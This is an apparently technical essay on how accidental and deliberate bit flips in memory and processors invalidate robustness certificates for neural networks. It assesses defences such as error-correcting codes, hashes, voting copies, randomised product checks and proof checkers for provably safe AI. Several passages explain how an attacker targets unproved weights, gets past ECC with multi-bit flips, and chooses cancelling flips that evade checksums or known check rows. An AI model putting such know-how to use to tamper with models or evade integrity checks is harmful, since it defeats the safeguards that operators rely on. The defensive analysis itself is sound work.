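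If each injection uses one random image, the bound applies to a random flip combined with a random image. A claim about every input in a region requires running a verifier on the faulty network in each trial. This is feasible for single flips in an ACAS Xu network, but sampling is then unnecessary because every flip can be checked. BFAVerifier's queries took 13 milliseconds each, and at that rate checking all 106,440 flips would take about 23 minutes, although a sound verifier may leave some of them undecided.

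David Stutz and colleagues give a guarantee that also works when some tests fail, in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2021). They study chips that save energy by running their memory at a low voltage, which makes some bits unreliable. Each bit flips independently with probability $p$. An engineer draws $l$ random flip patterns, applies each one to the network and measures the error rate on $n$ labelled test examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected error rate on new examples and new patterns exceeds the measured average by at most

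$$\sqrt{\ln\frac{n+1}{\delta}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{l}}\right)$$

The term with $l$ allows for unlucky flip patterns and the term with $n$ for unlucky test examples. With 10,000 examples, a million patterns and 99% confidence, the allowance is 4.1 percentage points. If the network gets 5% of the tests wrong, its expected error rate is therefore at most 9.1%. This guarantee is useful for an image classifier whose occasional mistakes are acceptable, but it doesn't cover the worst input or the worst pattern. Narrowing the allowance to 0.1 points would take more than 20 million labelled examples, however many patterns the engineer tried.

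Fault injection is impractical for establishing very small probabilities. Civil aviation commonly requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one per billion flight hours. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a billion bit flips are harmful takes about three billion injected flips with no failures.

The bound partly gets around this because it multiplies the harmful share by the chance of a flip. If that chance is $10^{-5}$ and the target is $10^{-9}$, the harmful share only has to be below $10^{-4}$, and 30,000 injections are enough. But the $10^{-5}$ also needs evidence, and field data has the same limit as injections. If a certain kind of fault never appeared in Delta's 17.4 million GPU-hours, its rate could still be as high as 170 FIT at 95% confidence. Lowering that to 1 FIT would require three billion device-hours without a fault. That is 100,000 devices running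 for more than three years, by which time the operator would probably be buying newer hardware with different faults.

Sampled flips must also resemble real ones. Most injection campaigns flip single bits at random, but when Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in the circuits of a data-centre GPU for *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, single-bit flips made up less than 40% of the bit-flip events, and the addresses of the corrupted values followed regular patterns. The errors were in computed results, not stored weights, but they still show that a million random single-bit injections may reveal little about a defective processor.

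### Faults that repeat or come in groups

Multiplying small probabilities works only if the faults are independent, and the Delta data contradicts that assumption. Suppose the error correction checks memory in groups of 256 bits. A GPU with 1.25 billion such groups would need to hold about 44,000 random flips before two landed in the same group. Delta nevertheless logged 32 double-bit errors, which suggests that single faults damaged several neighbouring bits or that some cells failed repeatedly. Most of these errors occurred on six GPUs during the system's testing phase, so the sample is closer to six independent events than to 32.

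Google's average of 820 FIT implies 0.0072 wrong outputs per processor per year. If errors occurred independently on all processors at that rate, the chance of two or more in a year on one machine would be about 1 in 39,000. But about one processor in 1,000 is defective, and at the median rate it makes about seven errors a year. The chance of two or more is then almost 1 in 1,000, nearly 40 times higher. The chance of any error at all is also about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 140 if errors were independent. Repeated faults therefore affect fewer machines, but they undermine any argument that a second error is too unlikely to consider.

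The rate can also change as hardware ages. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs and found that only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, while 40% appeared around a year after deployment. Once a GPU started making errors, it usually made them more often over time. A low rate measured on new hardware is therefore weak evidence that the rate will still be low a year later.

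These faults also depend on the data and the operating conditions. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the workloads that had exposed the defects, the worst GPU failed in every replay and the least affected failed in 0.000001% of them. A network could run correctly on a defective chip for months and then start to fail when its inputs change.

An analyst can handle some of this by treating a defective device as one event, with its own probability, and assuming that everything it computes may be wrong. The 1 in 1,000 in the ACAS Xu estimate is such a probability. The event lasts until someone finds and replaces the device, and reloading the weights does not shorten it. Mitra and colleagues report that on one server platform, tests just before deployment caught only 12% of the defective machines.

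### Flips that someone chooses

Physicists can measure how often cosmic rays strike, but deliberate flips have no natural rate. The number of past attacks on a system is a poor predictor of future ones, particularly after a new technique becomes public. Deliberate flips also change $P(B \mid A)$. An attacker who knows the weights picks a harmful bit, so $P(B \mid A)$ is 1 if the attacker can reach even one, however small the share of harmful bits.

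Zhang and colleagues proved 99.9% of the parameters safe for an ACAS Xu property, which left about 13 not proved safe. If each of those has one harmful bit, a random flip has about a 1 in 8,200 chance of hitting one of them. Even with 0.016 errors a year, the chance that an accidental single flip breaks the property is then about 2 in a million per year.

Suppose an attacker can search one gigabyte of graphics memory for a page with a weak cell at one of those 13 positions, and can then place the weights there. The chance that such a page exists is about one in three at the average density of weak cells that Hu and colleagues found on A6000 cards, if we ignore the direction in which each cell flips. With four gigabytes, the chance is about four in five. The network can therefore pass a strict test for accidental single flips and still be easy to attack. The worst-case proof fails because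 it has to cover all 13 bits.

Reloading also protects less against an attacker. A cosmic ray is very unlikely to flip the same bit again after a reload, but an attacker who has found a suitable weak cell can repeat the attack as soon as the correct weights are back at the same memory location. How much reloading helps then depends on how long the attacker needs for each flip. Hourly reloading helps if a flip takes a day, but if it takes a minute, the network runs with the wrong weight for most of every hour.

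## Keeping the running weights equal to the verified weights

Reloading the weights from a good copy restores a certificate's guarantee more effectively than any new analysis, because the machine then runs the network that the proof covers. Error-correcting memory continuously restores flipped bits to their correct values. Other protections check the network's results or train the network so that flips do less damage, but they support weaker claims than the original certificate. All of these methods fail to protect against some faults.

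### Error-correcting codes

An error-correcting code (ECC) adds check bits to each word of memory. Take the weight in the sign-stripping network that the machine stores as 0001. A small code puts these four data bits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of an eight-bit word and uses the other positions for check bits. There are three checks:

- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
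- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

The memory sets bits 1, 2 and 4 so that each group contains an even number of ones, and then sets bit 8 so that the whole word does too. The stored word is 11010010. If one of the first seven bits flips, the numbers of the failed checks add up to the flipped bit's position.

| Flipped positions | Failed checks | Number of ones | What the memory does | Weight the program reads |
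|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 and 4 | Odd | Flips position 6 back | 1 |
| 5 and 6 | 1 and 2 | Even | Reports an error it can't repair | None |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 1, 2 and 4 | Odd | Flips position 7 | −4 |
| 2, 4, 6 and 8 | None | Even | Nothing | 3 |

The error-correcting code repairs the flip in position 6, the same flip that earlier turned this weight into 3 and broke the 1.5 limit on the output. The program still reads 1, and the certificate holds. Three flips always fail the same checks as a single flip somewhere else, so the memory changes a fourth bit and reports a successful repair. One in five combinations of four flips passes every check.

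Real memory uses longer words, which need fewer check bits per data bit. On an A6000, Lin and colleagues found that turning on error correction slowed machine-learning inference by 3% to 10% and cut memory bandwidth by up to 12%. The check bits take up about 6% of the memory. NVIDIA recommended turning on error correction after the first GPU attack, which produced only single flips.

The later *GPUThor* attack weakened that defence. With error correction off, it produced roughly 189,000 flips in the tested parts of four GPUs. Lin and colleagues counted 387 groups of 16 bytes with two flips and two groups with three, so a code that repairs single flips would have corrected more than 99% of the flips. With error correction on, the A6000 still had an unrepairable double flip about once an hour. Each one made the GPU unusable until a reset, and recovery can take up to 20 minutes on a cloud service.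 The GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting the error, and the attacker's program used the corrupted data in that time. Some triple flips caused no alarm.

Lin and colleagues assume one check byte for every 16 data bytes. That is one bit too few to repair every single-bit flip and detect every double-bit flip. If one check bit covers the whole 136-bit word, the other seven can distinguish only 128 positions. Either the real layout is different or some double-bit flips go undetected.

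BFAVerifier's proofs for single parameters also may not cover the errors that get past the code. If a word holds 16 eight-bit weights, three flips can change three of them, and the false repair can change a fourth.

Error correction in memory guarantees only that a program reads back what was last written. When an attacker takes over the address tables, as Hu and colleagues did, and writes a new weight, the memory calculates valid check bits for it. Error correction also can't fix a wrong product from a defective multiplier or an error in the decoding circuit.

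### Hashes, reloading and incomplete repairs

Software can detect changed weights by comparing their checksum with one calculated when the network was known to be good. The simplest checksum is the sum of the weights in a layer. In the small four-bit network, the output weights −7, 0, 6 and −1 add up to −2. The two sign-bit flips that break its property turn 0 into −8 and turn −1 into 7. Either flip alone changes the sum, but both together leave it at −2.

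A cryptographic hash avoids this weakness. It turns the whole list of weights into a short code, such as 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second list with the same code. The hash has to cover the numbers the processor uses, including biases, scales and zero-points, because a hash of the file on disk doesn't detect an error made while loading or converting the weights. Hashing the program code as well would catch faults like the reversed jumps in OpenBLAS, as long as the altered code is still in memory when the check runs.

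A hash describes the weights only at the moment the checker reads them. Hashing four billion eight-bit weights at one gigabyte per second takes four seconds, and a flip that occurs just after the checker reads a weight goes undetected until the next round. Checking each layer just before it runs shortens the time between checking the weights and using them. The hardware can eliminate that delay only by checking the same copy of the weights that enters the multiplication, as they arrive.

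When a check fails, the machine can reload the weights from a copy that the fault could not reach, such as one in read-only storage, and hash them again. Rajagede and colleagues tested such a scheme on a small computer for cameras. It needed less than 2% extra memory, but slow reads from disk sometimes made it miss the deadline of four images per second. A certificate does not cover such delays, so the designer has to decide what the system does when the network's output is not ready in time.

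The checksum also needs protection. Rajagede and colleagues suggest keeping it in a secure part of memory or refreshing it periodically. Refreshing is safe only if the new value comes from weights known to be good. If the weights were already corrupted, they would match the new checksum, and later checks would miss the corruption.

Some repairs restore accuracy but not the original weights. RADAR, a checksum defence, divides the weights into groups and sets a group to zero if its checksum is wrong. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (Pranto, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested RADAR on ResNet20 after 15 bit flips had cut its accuracy from 90.1% to 18.0%, and the repair raised accuracy to 81.1%. The old certificate does not cover the repaired network, because the zeroed weights differ from the verified ones.

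*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) looks for unusual activations instead and moves suspicious weights towards values typical of their layer. Its monitor reached up to 98% detection accuracy on image models and between 74% and 95% on language models, and it made inference about 10% slower. It may catch faults that a weight checksum misses, since it monitors what the network computes. But if it misses a fault, the network stays faulty without an alarm, and a repaired network's weights again differ from the verified ones.

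### Check bits hidden in the weights

*SANAI* avoids extra memory by storing check bits inside the network. It measures which layers lose the most accuracy when bits flip, protects the top few bits of the weights in those layers, and stores the check bits in the lowest bits of the weights in less sensitive layers. The stronger of its two codes repairs up to 12 flips in a block. A secret key determines which weights share a block, so an attacker can't easily concentrate flips in one.

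The key matters when an attacker chooses the flips. One test made 500 chosen flips on ResNet-18 with the weaker code, which repairs four flips per block. When blocks held neighbouring weights, one block received 14 flips, and accuracy after repair was 10.1%. With keyed grouping, no block received more than three flips, and accuracy after repair was 94.9%.

Embedding the check bits changes some weights slightly. Accuracy on small images stayed the same to two decimal places, but a certificate for the original network no longer applies exactly. The simplest remedy is to embed the check bits first and then run the verifier on the modified network.

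The repair also leaves some errors uncorrected by design. In a test on ResNet-18, the code protected 19% of the weights and covered only the top three bits of each. Flips in the other five bits can still change a protected weight by up to 31 steps, and the code does not cover the remaining 81% of the weights. A certificate for the repaired network would have to allow for all of these errors. Accuracy was 95.1% without flips and 94.5% when 6% of the bits in the protected layers flipped. It fell to 89.3% when flips also hit the layers that hold the check bits, at a rate of 12%.

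A separate hardware version checks weights as they travel from memory to the multipliers, which closes the gap between checking a weight and using it. It detects any single flip and adds 0.41% to the chip's area, but it only raises an alarm and leaves the repair to software. The designers rejected a version that repairs weights immediately, partly because it silently made wrong repairs in 44% to 47% of blocks with too many flips to repair. A fault in the alarm signal could still hide a changed weight.

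### Duplicated and voting networks

A machine can also run the network twice and compare the answers. If a fault affects only one run, this supports the claim that either the property holds or an alarm goes off. The runs need separate copies of the weights, since two runs that read the same flipped weight produce the same error. They also need separate processors to detect a permanently defective multiplier, which can give the same wrong product each time.

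With three copies, a majority vote gives the verified network's result as long as at most one copy is faulty, so no alarm is necessary. This takes roughly three times the computation. On a task with 100 kinds of image and a 200-millisecond deadline, Rajagede and colleagues could reach nearly 75% accuracy with one unprotected network, but only about 67% with three copies of a network small enough to meet the deadline.

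Their own system, NAPER, reached about 74%. It trains two different networks of the same shape and averages their scores. For each pair of corresponding weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, it also stores

$$\delta = \theta_1 + \theta_2$$

If this equation does not hold in some layer, NAPER uses checksums to find the damaged part. The healthy network keeps running while the system repairs the other one by calculating $\theta_1 = \delta - \theta_2$. Inference was about 40% faster than with three copies, but memory use was about the same.

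This repair is exact for integers if $\delta$ has enough bits. With 32-bit floating-point weights, rounding can change the recovered value. If $\theta_1$ is about 0.1 and $\theta_2$ is 1, the error can be about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, so even a successful repair may not restore the verified bits.

Averaging may also fail to preserve a property that both networks satisfy. If both have a positive margin for the correct class everywhere in a region, the average does too, because the average of two positive numbers is positive. But suppose an ACAS Xu network must never give "clear of conflict" the lowest score. Both networks score it 1 and each strong turn 5. One scores weak left 0 and weak right 5, and the other scores weak left 5 and weak right 0, so both satisfy the property. The averages are 1 for "clear of conflict", 2.5 for each weak turn and 5 for each strong turn, so the combined system violates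 it. The verifier therefore has to analyse the average as well as each network alone.

NAPER covers only stored parameters; Rajagede and colleagues exclude faults in circuits, program code and temporary results. Recovery requires that no more than one of $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ and $\delta$ is damaged in any layer. In any voting system, a fault in the part that compares the answers can also undo the protection.

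### Checking matrix products

Most of a network's computation consists of multiplying weight matrices by activations, and a machine can check such a product much faster than it can repeat it. The output matrix of the small network, without its scale, is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} -7 & 0 \\ 6 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both of its columns add up to −1, so the two unscaled scores must add up to $-h_1 - h_2$. If the sign bit of the 0 flips, the first score drops by $8h_2$ and the sum no longer matches, so the check detects the wrong weight. It would also detect an error of the same size in the multiplication.

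The column sums have to come from the verified weights. If the machine recalculates them from the weights in memory, both sides of the comparison contain the same flip and the check passes. Even with correct column sums, the check misses the same pair of sign-bit flips that the simple checksum misses, because the errors of $-8h_2$ and $8h_2$ cancel.

A randomised check, named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, makes such cancellations unlikely. Suppose a layer should compute $Z = WA$, where each column of $A$ holds the activations for one input. Before deployment, the engineer draws a row $r$ of random zeros and ones and calculates $u = rW$ from the verified weights. At run time, the machine tests whether

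$$rZ = uA$$

If the product is wrong, the error matrix $E = Z - WA$ has at least one entry $e_{ij}$ that is not zero. The difference between the two sides of the test in column $j$ is

$$r_i e_{ij} + \sum_{k \ne i} r_k e_{kj}$$

Once the other random numbers are chosen, the sum on the right is fixed. Changing $r_i$ from 0 to 1 changes the total by $e_{ij}$, so at most one of the two values makes the total zero. The test therefore misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2. With $t$ independent rows, this probability is at most $2^{-t}$, which is less than one in a million for 20 rows.

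The double sign flip in the small network reaches this limit, because the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) detect it but (0, 0) and (1, 1) miss it. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, checking with 20 rows takes about 1% as many multiplications as the product.

This calculation assumes that the random rows are independent of the fault. An attacker who knows the rows can look for flips that cancel out in the check. A check that reuses the same rows may also keep missing the same flipped weight, so running the network again adds no protection. Fresh rows solve this, but the machine must then calculate $rW$ again from a trusted copy of the weights.

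With integers that don't overflow, the comparison can be exact. In floating point, the check has to allow for small rounding differences, so it will miss small errors. The certificate therefore needs enough margin to hold despite those errors.

The check does not cover biases added afterwards, ReLUs, pooling or the final choice of the highest score. These steps take little computation, so the machine can run them twice. A flip in the stored row $u$ usually causes a false alarm. A comparison that always returns "equal" disables the protection without any sign, but an operator can test for this fault by regularly giving the checker a wrong product.

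An alarm also has to arrive before the system acts on the network's output. The A6000 kept using corrupted data for 10 milliseconds, which would be too long for a system that sends each result straight to a motor.

### Training networks to tolerate flips

Training can reduce the harm from a flip without detecting or repairing it. Pranto and colleagues penalise the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly its slope changes as the weights change. They tested 32-bit floating-point weights, and they call a parameter erratic if flipping one of its bits can remove more than 10% of the network's accuracy.

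| Network | Erratic parameters, ordinary training | Erratic parameters, Hessian-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, digits | 46.6% | 34.6% |
| ResNet18, small photographs | 40.1% | 33.6% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 43.4% | 36.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny, ImageNet | 43.7% | 36.8% |

The attack from *Bit-Flip Attack* needed 31 flips instead of 13 to ruin an ImageNet ResNet18, and 29 instead of 11 for a ResNet50. Despite these gains, the ResNet18 trained on small photographs still has 3.7 million erratic parameters. Curvature describes the loss near the current weights, but a flip in the highest exponent bit moves a weight far away. HERO, an earlier method that trains networks to tolerate small, bounded weight changes, reduced the share of erratic parameters in another digit classifier by only about one percentage point.

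*LEAN* (Rahaman and Bhunia, 2026) also takes the size of the flip into account. It estimates the damage from a sign-bit flip in an eight-bit weight with the same gradient formula that attackers use to rank flips. Training penalises unusually large weights because the largest weight in a layer sets the scale, so halving that weight halves the size of every sign-bit flip in the layer. A second penalty lowers the gradient for the 1% of weights with the highest estimated damage. Across nine combinations of image model and dataset, the number of highly sensitive weights fell by a factor of 5 to 13, and accuracy fell by at most half a point.

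This estimate was checked with real flips. In ResNet-18, the average rise in loss per flip for the 100 worst weights found fell from 0.031 to 0.009. A strong gradient penalty alone made the sensitive group look three times smaller but didn't change the damage from those flips. A lower estimated sensitivity is therefore weak evidence unless the flips are also tested.

Without an error-correcting code, networks trained with LEAN or any of four other defences fell to chance accuracy within 50 to 100 chosen flips. With a code on the most sensitive 1% of weights, the LEAN network kept 94% accuracy after 300 flips in all three training runs. After 500 flips, it kept that accuracy in two runs and fell to chance in the third. Rahaman and Bhunia assumed, without simulating the code, that it corrects every flip in the bits it covers. This holds only if no block collects more flips than the code can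 repair.

These methods can lower the average damage from random flips, but one remaining harmful flip is enough to break a property. An engineer would still have to run a verifier such as BFAVerifier on the trained network to get a certificate. Sign-bit flips cause smaller changes with LEAN, which might make verification easier by narrowing the intervals, but Rahaman and Bhunia did not test this.

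Range restriction gave no protection against CoarseHammer, but a verifier can use its limits on activations in a proof. Suppose the restriction keeps a hidden node's output between 0 and 6. The verifier can let that output take any value in the range and check the property again. If the property still holds, it will hold after any number of flips in the weights entering that node, as long as the restriction also stops NaN from passing through.

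With this test, covering faults at each hidden node separately in an ACAS Xu network would take only 300 queries, compared with more than 26,000 for BFAVerifier. But the test is very demanding. In the small network, the proof fails because the two classes tie if hidden node 2 falls to 0, even though no single flip in the weights entering that node does any harm.

### Protecting only the weights a verifier flags

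A designer can combine a proof with a code by protecting only the parameters that BFAVerifier could not prove safe. In the small network, these are the output weights 0 and −1 and the two output biases. Storing all four with the eight-bit code from earlier adds 16 bits to the network's 48. The code repairs any single-bit flip in these four parameters, and the proof shows that the property still holds after a single-bit flip in any other parameter. The property therefore survives every single-bit flip, including the six that break it in the unprotected network.

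For an ACAS Xu property with 99.9% of parameters proved safe, about 13 parameters need protection, or 104 bits out of 106,440. Keeping three copies of them would add only 208 bits. This is far cheaper than protecting the whole network, but it suffices only under several conditions:

- The list must come from a sound verifier and combine the unproved parameters for every certified property and region.
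- The code must correct every fault that the fault model allows in a listed parameter, including flips in the check bits. The eight-bit code repairs one flip per word, so it is not enough for a model with up to four.
- The machine must repair a listed weight before using it.
- Something else must protect the scales, the program code and the arithmetic.
- Flips in unlisted parameters must not accumulate, since two harmless flips can break the property together.

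Periodic reloading helps meet the last condition when faults are accidental, but an attacker who can flip bits in two unlisted weights between reloads can still get around the protection.

Choosing which weights to protect by average sensitivity cannot replace a verifier's list. In one *SANAI* test, the code repaired every protected block of an ImageNet ResNet-18 after 500 chosen flips, but accuracy was still 1.5% because flips had damaged the unprotected 90% of the network. LEAN's ranking also failed to stop attacks that made ImageNet ResNets confuse one class with another. It used the average loss over many classes, so the weights that mattered for one particular class ranked too low to be protected.

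## What fallible hardware means for proposals to prove AI systems safe

Some AI safety researchers want developers to prove that very powerful AI systems are safe before anyone runs them. Such a proof would depend on the hardware just as a certificate for a small network does.

### Proofs that extend to the hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that mathematical proof is the only reliable way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. No system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement or do something provably impossible. They want powerful computers to run only software with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a formal specification. They expect this software to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify, though neural networks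 could help discover the algorithms.

Their plan includes "provably compliant hardware", such as a GPU that refuses to run any program without a valid proof. They list a framework for such hardware as an open research problem. They suggest treating a physical device as an approximation of a computation, bounding the approximation error, and deriving limits on the device's behaviour from that bound.

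The paper discusses physical tampering but never mentions bit flips or Rowhammer. It proposes devices that sense temperature, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields, and erase their cryptographic keys when they detect an attack. Such sensors would probably miss Rowhammer, because the attacker only runs a program that reads memory in an unusual pattern. Tegmark and Omohundro also cite John von Neumann's work on building reliable systems from unreliable parts, and want to extend it from random failures to deliberate attacks.

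"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" supports its case with Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. The paper concludes that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. But a proof rules out violations only on machines that satisfy the axioms. If the axioms describe memory that always returns the last value written to it, a safety proof based on them does not apply to a machine with a flipped bit.

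### Guarantees relative to a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader framework, in which a world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Reluplex co-author Clark Barrett. Without a world model, a verifier can check only relations between inputs and outputs, as with the neural network certificates in earlier sections.

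The definition requires the world model to cover every future effect of the system and its environment that is relevant to the specification. Read literally, this includes any bit flip that could lead to a forbidden effect. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that attackers have hacked formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware, citing Mutlu and Kim's 2019 retrospective on Rowhammer. They describe a remedy from Tegmark and Omohundro, who propose building larger verified systems out of simple components, such as memory chips and processors, that have physics-based proofs and a protocol guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering.

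A safety guarantee can be probabilistic. A sound upper bound on the probability of failure reaches level 9 on the paper's 0-to-10 scale of verifiers. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark similarly proposes making AGI illegal unless it has provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds. Unlike a claim of absolute safety, a quantitative bound can include a small allowance for hardware faults.

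### What the critics say about the physical world

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an early objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. This objection is weak for bit flips, because charge leaking from a memory cell involves no unknown physics. But engineers don't know the details of each chip, such as which cells leak fastest and how that changes with age. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the general problem in a footnote, where they say that even a perfect model of physics is not enough, because safety also depends on initial conditions that physics alone can't supply.

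Other critics focus on the gap between a design and the machine built from it. Engineers used a formal tool to check the design of a computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The check could rule out design errors, but not a short circuit or a defective transistor during the landing. A buyer would also have trouble confirming that a particular chip matches the design in a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves give the example of a hidden capacitor that a rare instruction gradually charges until it opens a backdoor.

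Supporters of these proposals concede that nobody can prevent all physical failures, but say that engineers can bound the probability of such failures and limit the damage. For Rowhammer, they suggest modelling the electromagnetic physics of memory chips, finding every access pattern that flips bits, and automatically rewriting programs so that they never produce those patterns.

Research on memory chips suggests that a physics-based proof of safety would be difficult. *Revisiting DRAM Read Disturbance* (Luo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2025) reports inconsistencies between measurements on real chips and device-level studies of how bit flips arise. A physics-based proof would depend on a device-level model, so it could miss dangerous patterns that occur in real chips. The paper also describes RowPress, in which a program flips nearby bits by keeping a row of memory open for a long time. A model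 that covered only flips caused by repeatedly opening a row would have missed this effect.

The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar objection about biology, calling the necessary modelling "wildly past the state of the art". The speaker supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other safety work. Bit flips are much easier to model than biology because an analyst can list the results of every flip. The physics of the chip matters only for deciding which flips to include and how likely they are.

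These positions leave a developer with three options: include faults in the model and prove the property under them, prove the property for working hardware and estimate the risk from faults separately, or check each output with a small trusted component to avoid having to trust the rest of the hardware.

### Including the faults in the proof

Researchers can now formally model bit flips in both ordinary programs and neural networks. In *Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer*, Berger and Naseredini (2026) define what a program does, step by step, when bits can flip as it runs. The usual definitions assume that reading or writing one memory location never changes another. Theirs drops this assumption and takes the probabilities of flips from a separate fault model, so an analyst doesn't need to describe the physics of the memory. For example, a program that stores 1 and reads it back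 might get 1 with a high probability and 3 with a low one. They say that no earlier formal framework connected Rowhammer faults with program behaviour. Their programming language is idealised, so applying the method to real software would take more work.

Zhang and colleagues describe BFAVerifier as the first method for verifying that bit-flip attacks on neural networks are absent. The table compares a language model with the networks BFAVerifier has handled, assuming eight-bit weights throughout.

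| Network | Parameters | Single-bit flips | Pairs of flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,305 | 106,440 | 5.7 billion |
| Largest network with full proofs against flips | About 130,000 | About 1 million | About 540 billion |
| Small language model | 4 billion | 32 billion | $5 \times 10^{20}$ |

BFAVerifier's bound step took 34 minutes for networks with about 120,000 parameters. The language model has 33,000 times as many, so it would need about 33,000 times as many queries, each on a network 33,000 times larger. If the time per query grows in proportion to network size, covering one region would take about 72,000 years on one GPU.

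A company with 100,000 GPUs could do that in less than nine months, so computing power may not be the main obstacle. Looser bounds are a more serious obstacle, because they get worse with depth and language models have dozens of layers. Their attention layers also multiply signals by one another, which the networks tested so far do not do. There is also usually no formal property to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even defining "harmful" advice from a chatbot would require a very detailed model of the world.

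### A software proof and a separate hardware estimate

A developer can instead prove the property for working hardware and then bound the probability that a fault invalidates the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for a world model that may be wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a system with a proof should satisfy the specification with probability at least

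$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

Suppose each step is one hour and the world model assumes that no stored weight flips. At the error rate from the Delta supercomputer, one copy of the four-billion-weight model has $\epsilon = 1.84 \times 10^{-7}$. Over a year, or 8,760 steps, the formula gives 99.8%. For 10,000 copies, it gives about one in ten million, because some copy will almost certainly contain a flip. Like the earlier bound for this model, the formula counts every flip as a violation.

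It also requires $\epsilon$ to hold at each step regardless of what happened before. Without that assumption, the safe bound is $1 - n\epsilon$, which is negative for the 10,000 copies and so guarantees nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly note that if two independent components each fail at a rate of at most $1/n$, both fail together at a rate of at most $1/n^2$. That bound does not apply to two copies of a network on the same defective processor, because they are not independent.

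This approach works for models of any size, since the calculation needs only the number of bits and their error rate. However, it still needs a software proof, and large models don't have one. Suppose testing shows only that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of a model's answers are unsafe. A copy that gives a million answers a year could then give nearly 100 unsafe ones, even on perfect hardware.

A persistent flip could add to this number. If every answer after a flip were unsafe, each copy would give an average of about 800 unsafe answers a year without reloading, and about two with daily reloading. Most flips would do much less harm, so with regular reloading the software's untested behaviour is probably the larger risk.

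Deliberate flips have no natural rate to use for $\epsilon$. Dalrymple and colleagues face a similar difficulty with human behaviour, and suggest a world model that lists possible behaviours without giving them probabilities. The verifier then has to prove the property for each one. A fault model such as "any one weight, up to two bits" similarly defines an attacker's possible flips without giving them probabilities, but for a large network the verifier again has to check billions of flips.

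### Checking each output with a small program

A large AI system can also produce each output together with a proof that the output meets the specification. A small program checks the proof before anything acts on the output. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is very hard. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a 300-line Python program that checks proofs in Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. People need to understand only the specification and the checker, and AI must not write the checker.

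Bit flips in the large system then affect its reliability more than its safety. If a flip causes the model to produce a faulty proof, the checker rejects the output. Any proof the checker accepts is valid even if the model is damaged, because validity doesn't depend on how the model found the proof. The developer therefore doesn't need a fault model for the billions of weights.

The checker has far fewer bits that could flip than the language model does. If each of the checker's 300 lines has 40 characters, it takes up 96,000 bits, compared with 32 billion for the model. A Python program also needs an interpreter. If that takes up five megabytes, the total rises to about 40 million bits, 800 times fewer than in the model. At the Delta rate, the expected number of errors in the checker and interpreter is about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ a year, compared with 0.0016 for the model.

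Making the checker smaller helps less against a defective processor. The 1 in 1,000 chance of a defect from Google's data applies to the whole chip, although a small checker may use fewer of its circuits. Running the checker on two chips takes little extra computation, and the system can be designed to act only when both accept the proof. If defects are independent, the chance that both chips are defective is 1 in a million, and both would have to accept the same invalid proof to cause harm.

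The specification also needs protection from bit flips. Suppose it limits a motor's speed to 64, stored as 01000000. If the leftmost bit flips, the limit becomes 192, and the checker will accept a correct proof that the speed stays below 192. The output must also stay the same between being checked and being used. Both the specification and the output are small enough to store in several copies.

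Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that an operating system could save time by verifying each program only once and remembering the result. A bit flip in a program after that check would go unnoticed unless the system also hashed the program before each run, which is much faster than checking the proof again.

### Filters for outputs without proofs

For outputs that come without a proof, a filter can sometimes enforce a simple rule. For example, one could check whether an ACAS Xu network's inputs fall within the limits in the rule about a close intruder straight ahead. If they all do, the filter would replace any "clear of conflict" output with the best-scoring turn. The filter would store fewer than ten limits, or at most 320 bits, while each network has 425,760 bits in 32-bit form. As long as the filter worked correctly, the rule would hold after any number of flips in the network. But the damaged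 network would still choose the turn, so the aircraft could turn the wrong way.

Recognising harmful text or images usually takes another neural network, whose weights are also vulnerable to bit flips. If that filter has 100,000 weights and a simple structure, BFAVerifier might prove that it tolerates flips for some input regions. A filter with a billion weights is too large to verify, as is the model it guards. Putting the filter in the same memory as that model exposes both to the same attack, as happened to the shadow model in the CoarseHammer tests. A small filter is easier to protect because it can run on a separate chip with its own internal memory.

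Blocking an output is safe only if the system can do without it. A chatbot can decline to answer, but an aircraft in flight still needs advice. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with monitors that check the world model's assumptions while the car is running and a backup system that meets a smaller set of safety rules. A failed hash check on the weights could trigger the same kind of backup, which would need its own memory and processor to avoid the fault that disabled the main system.
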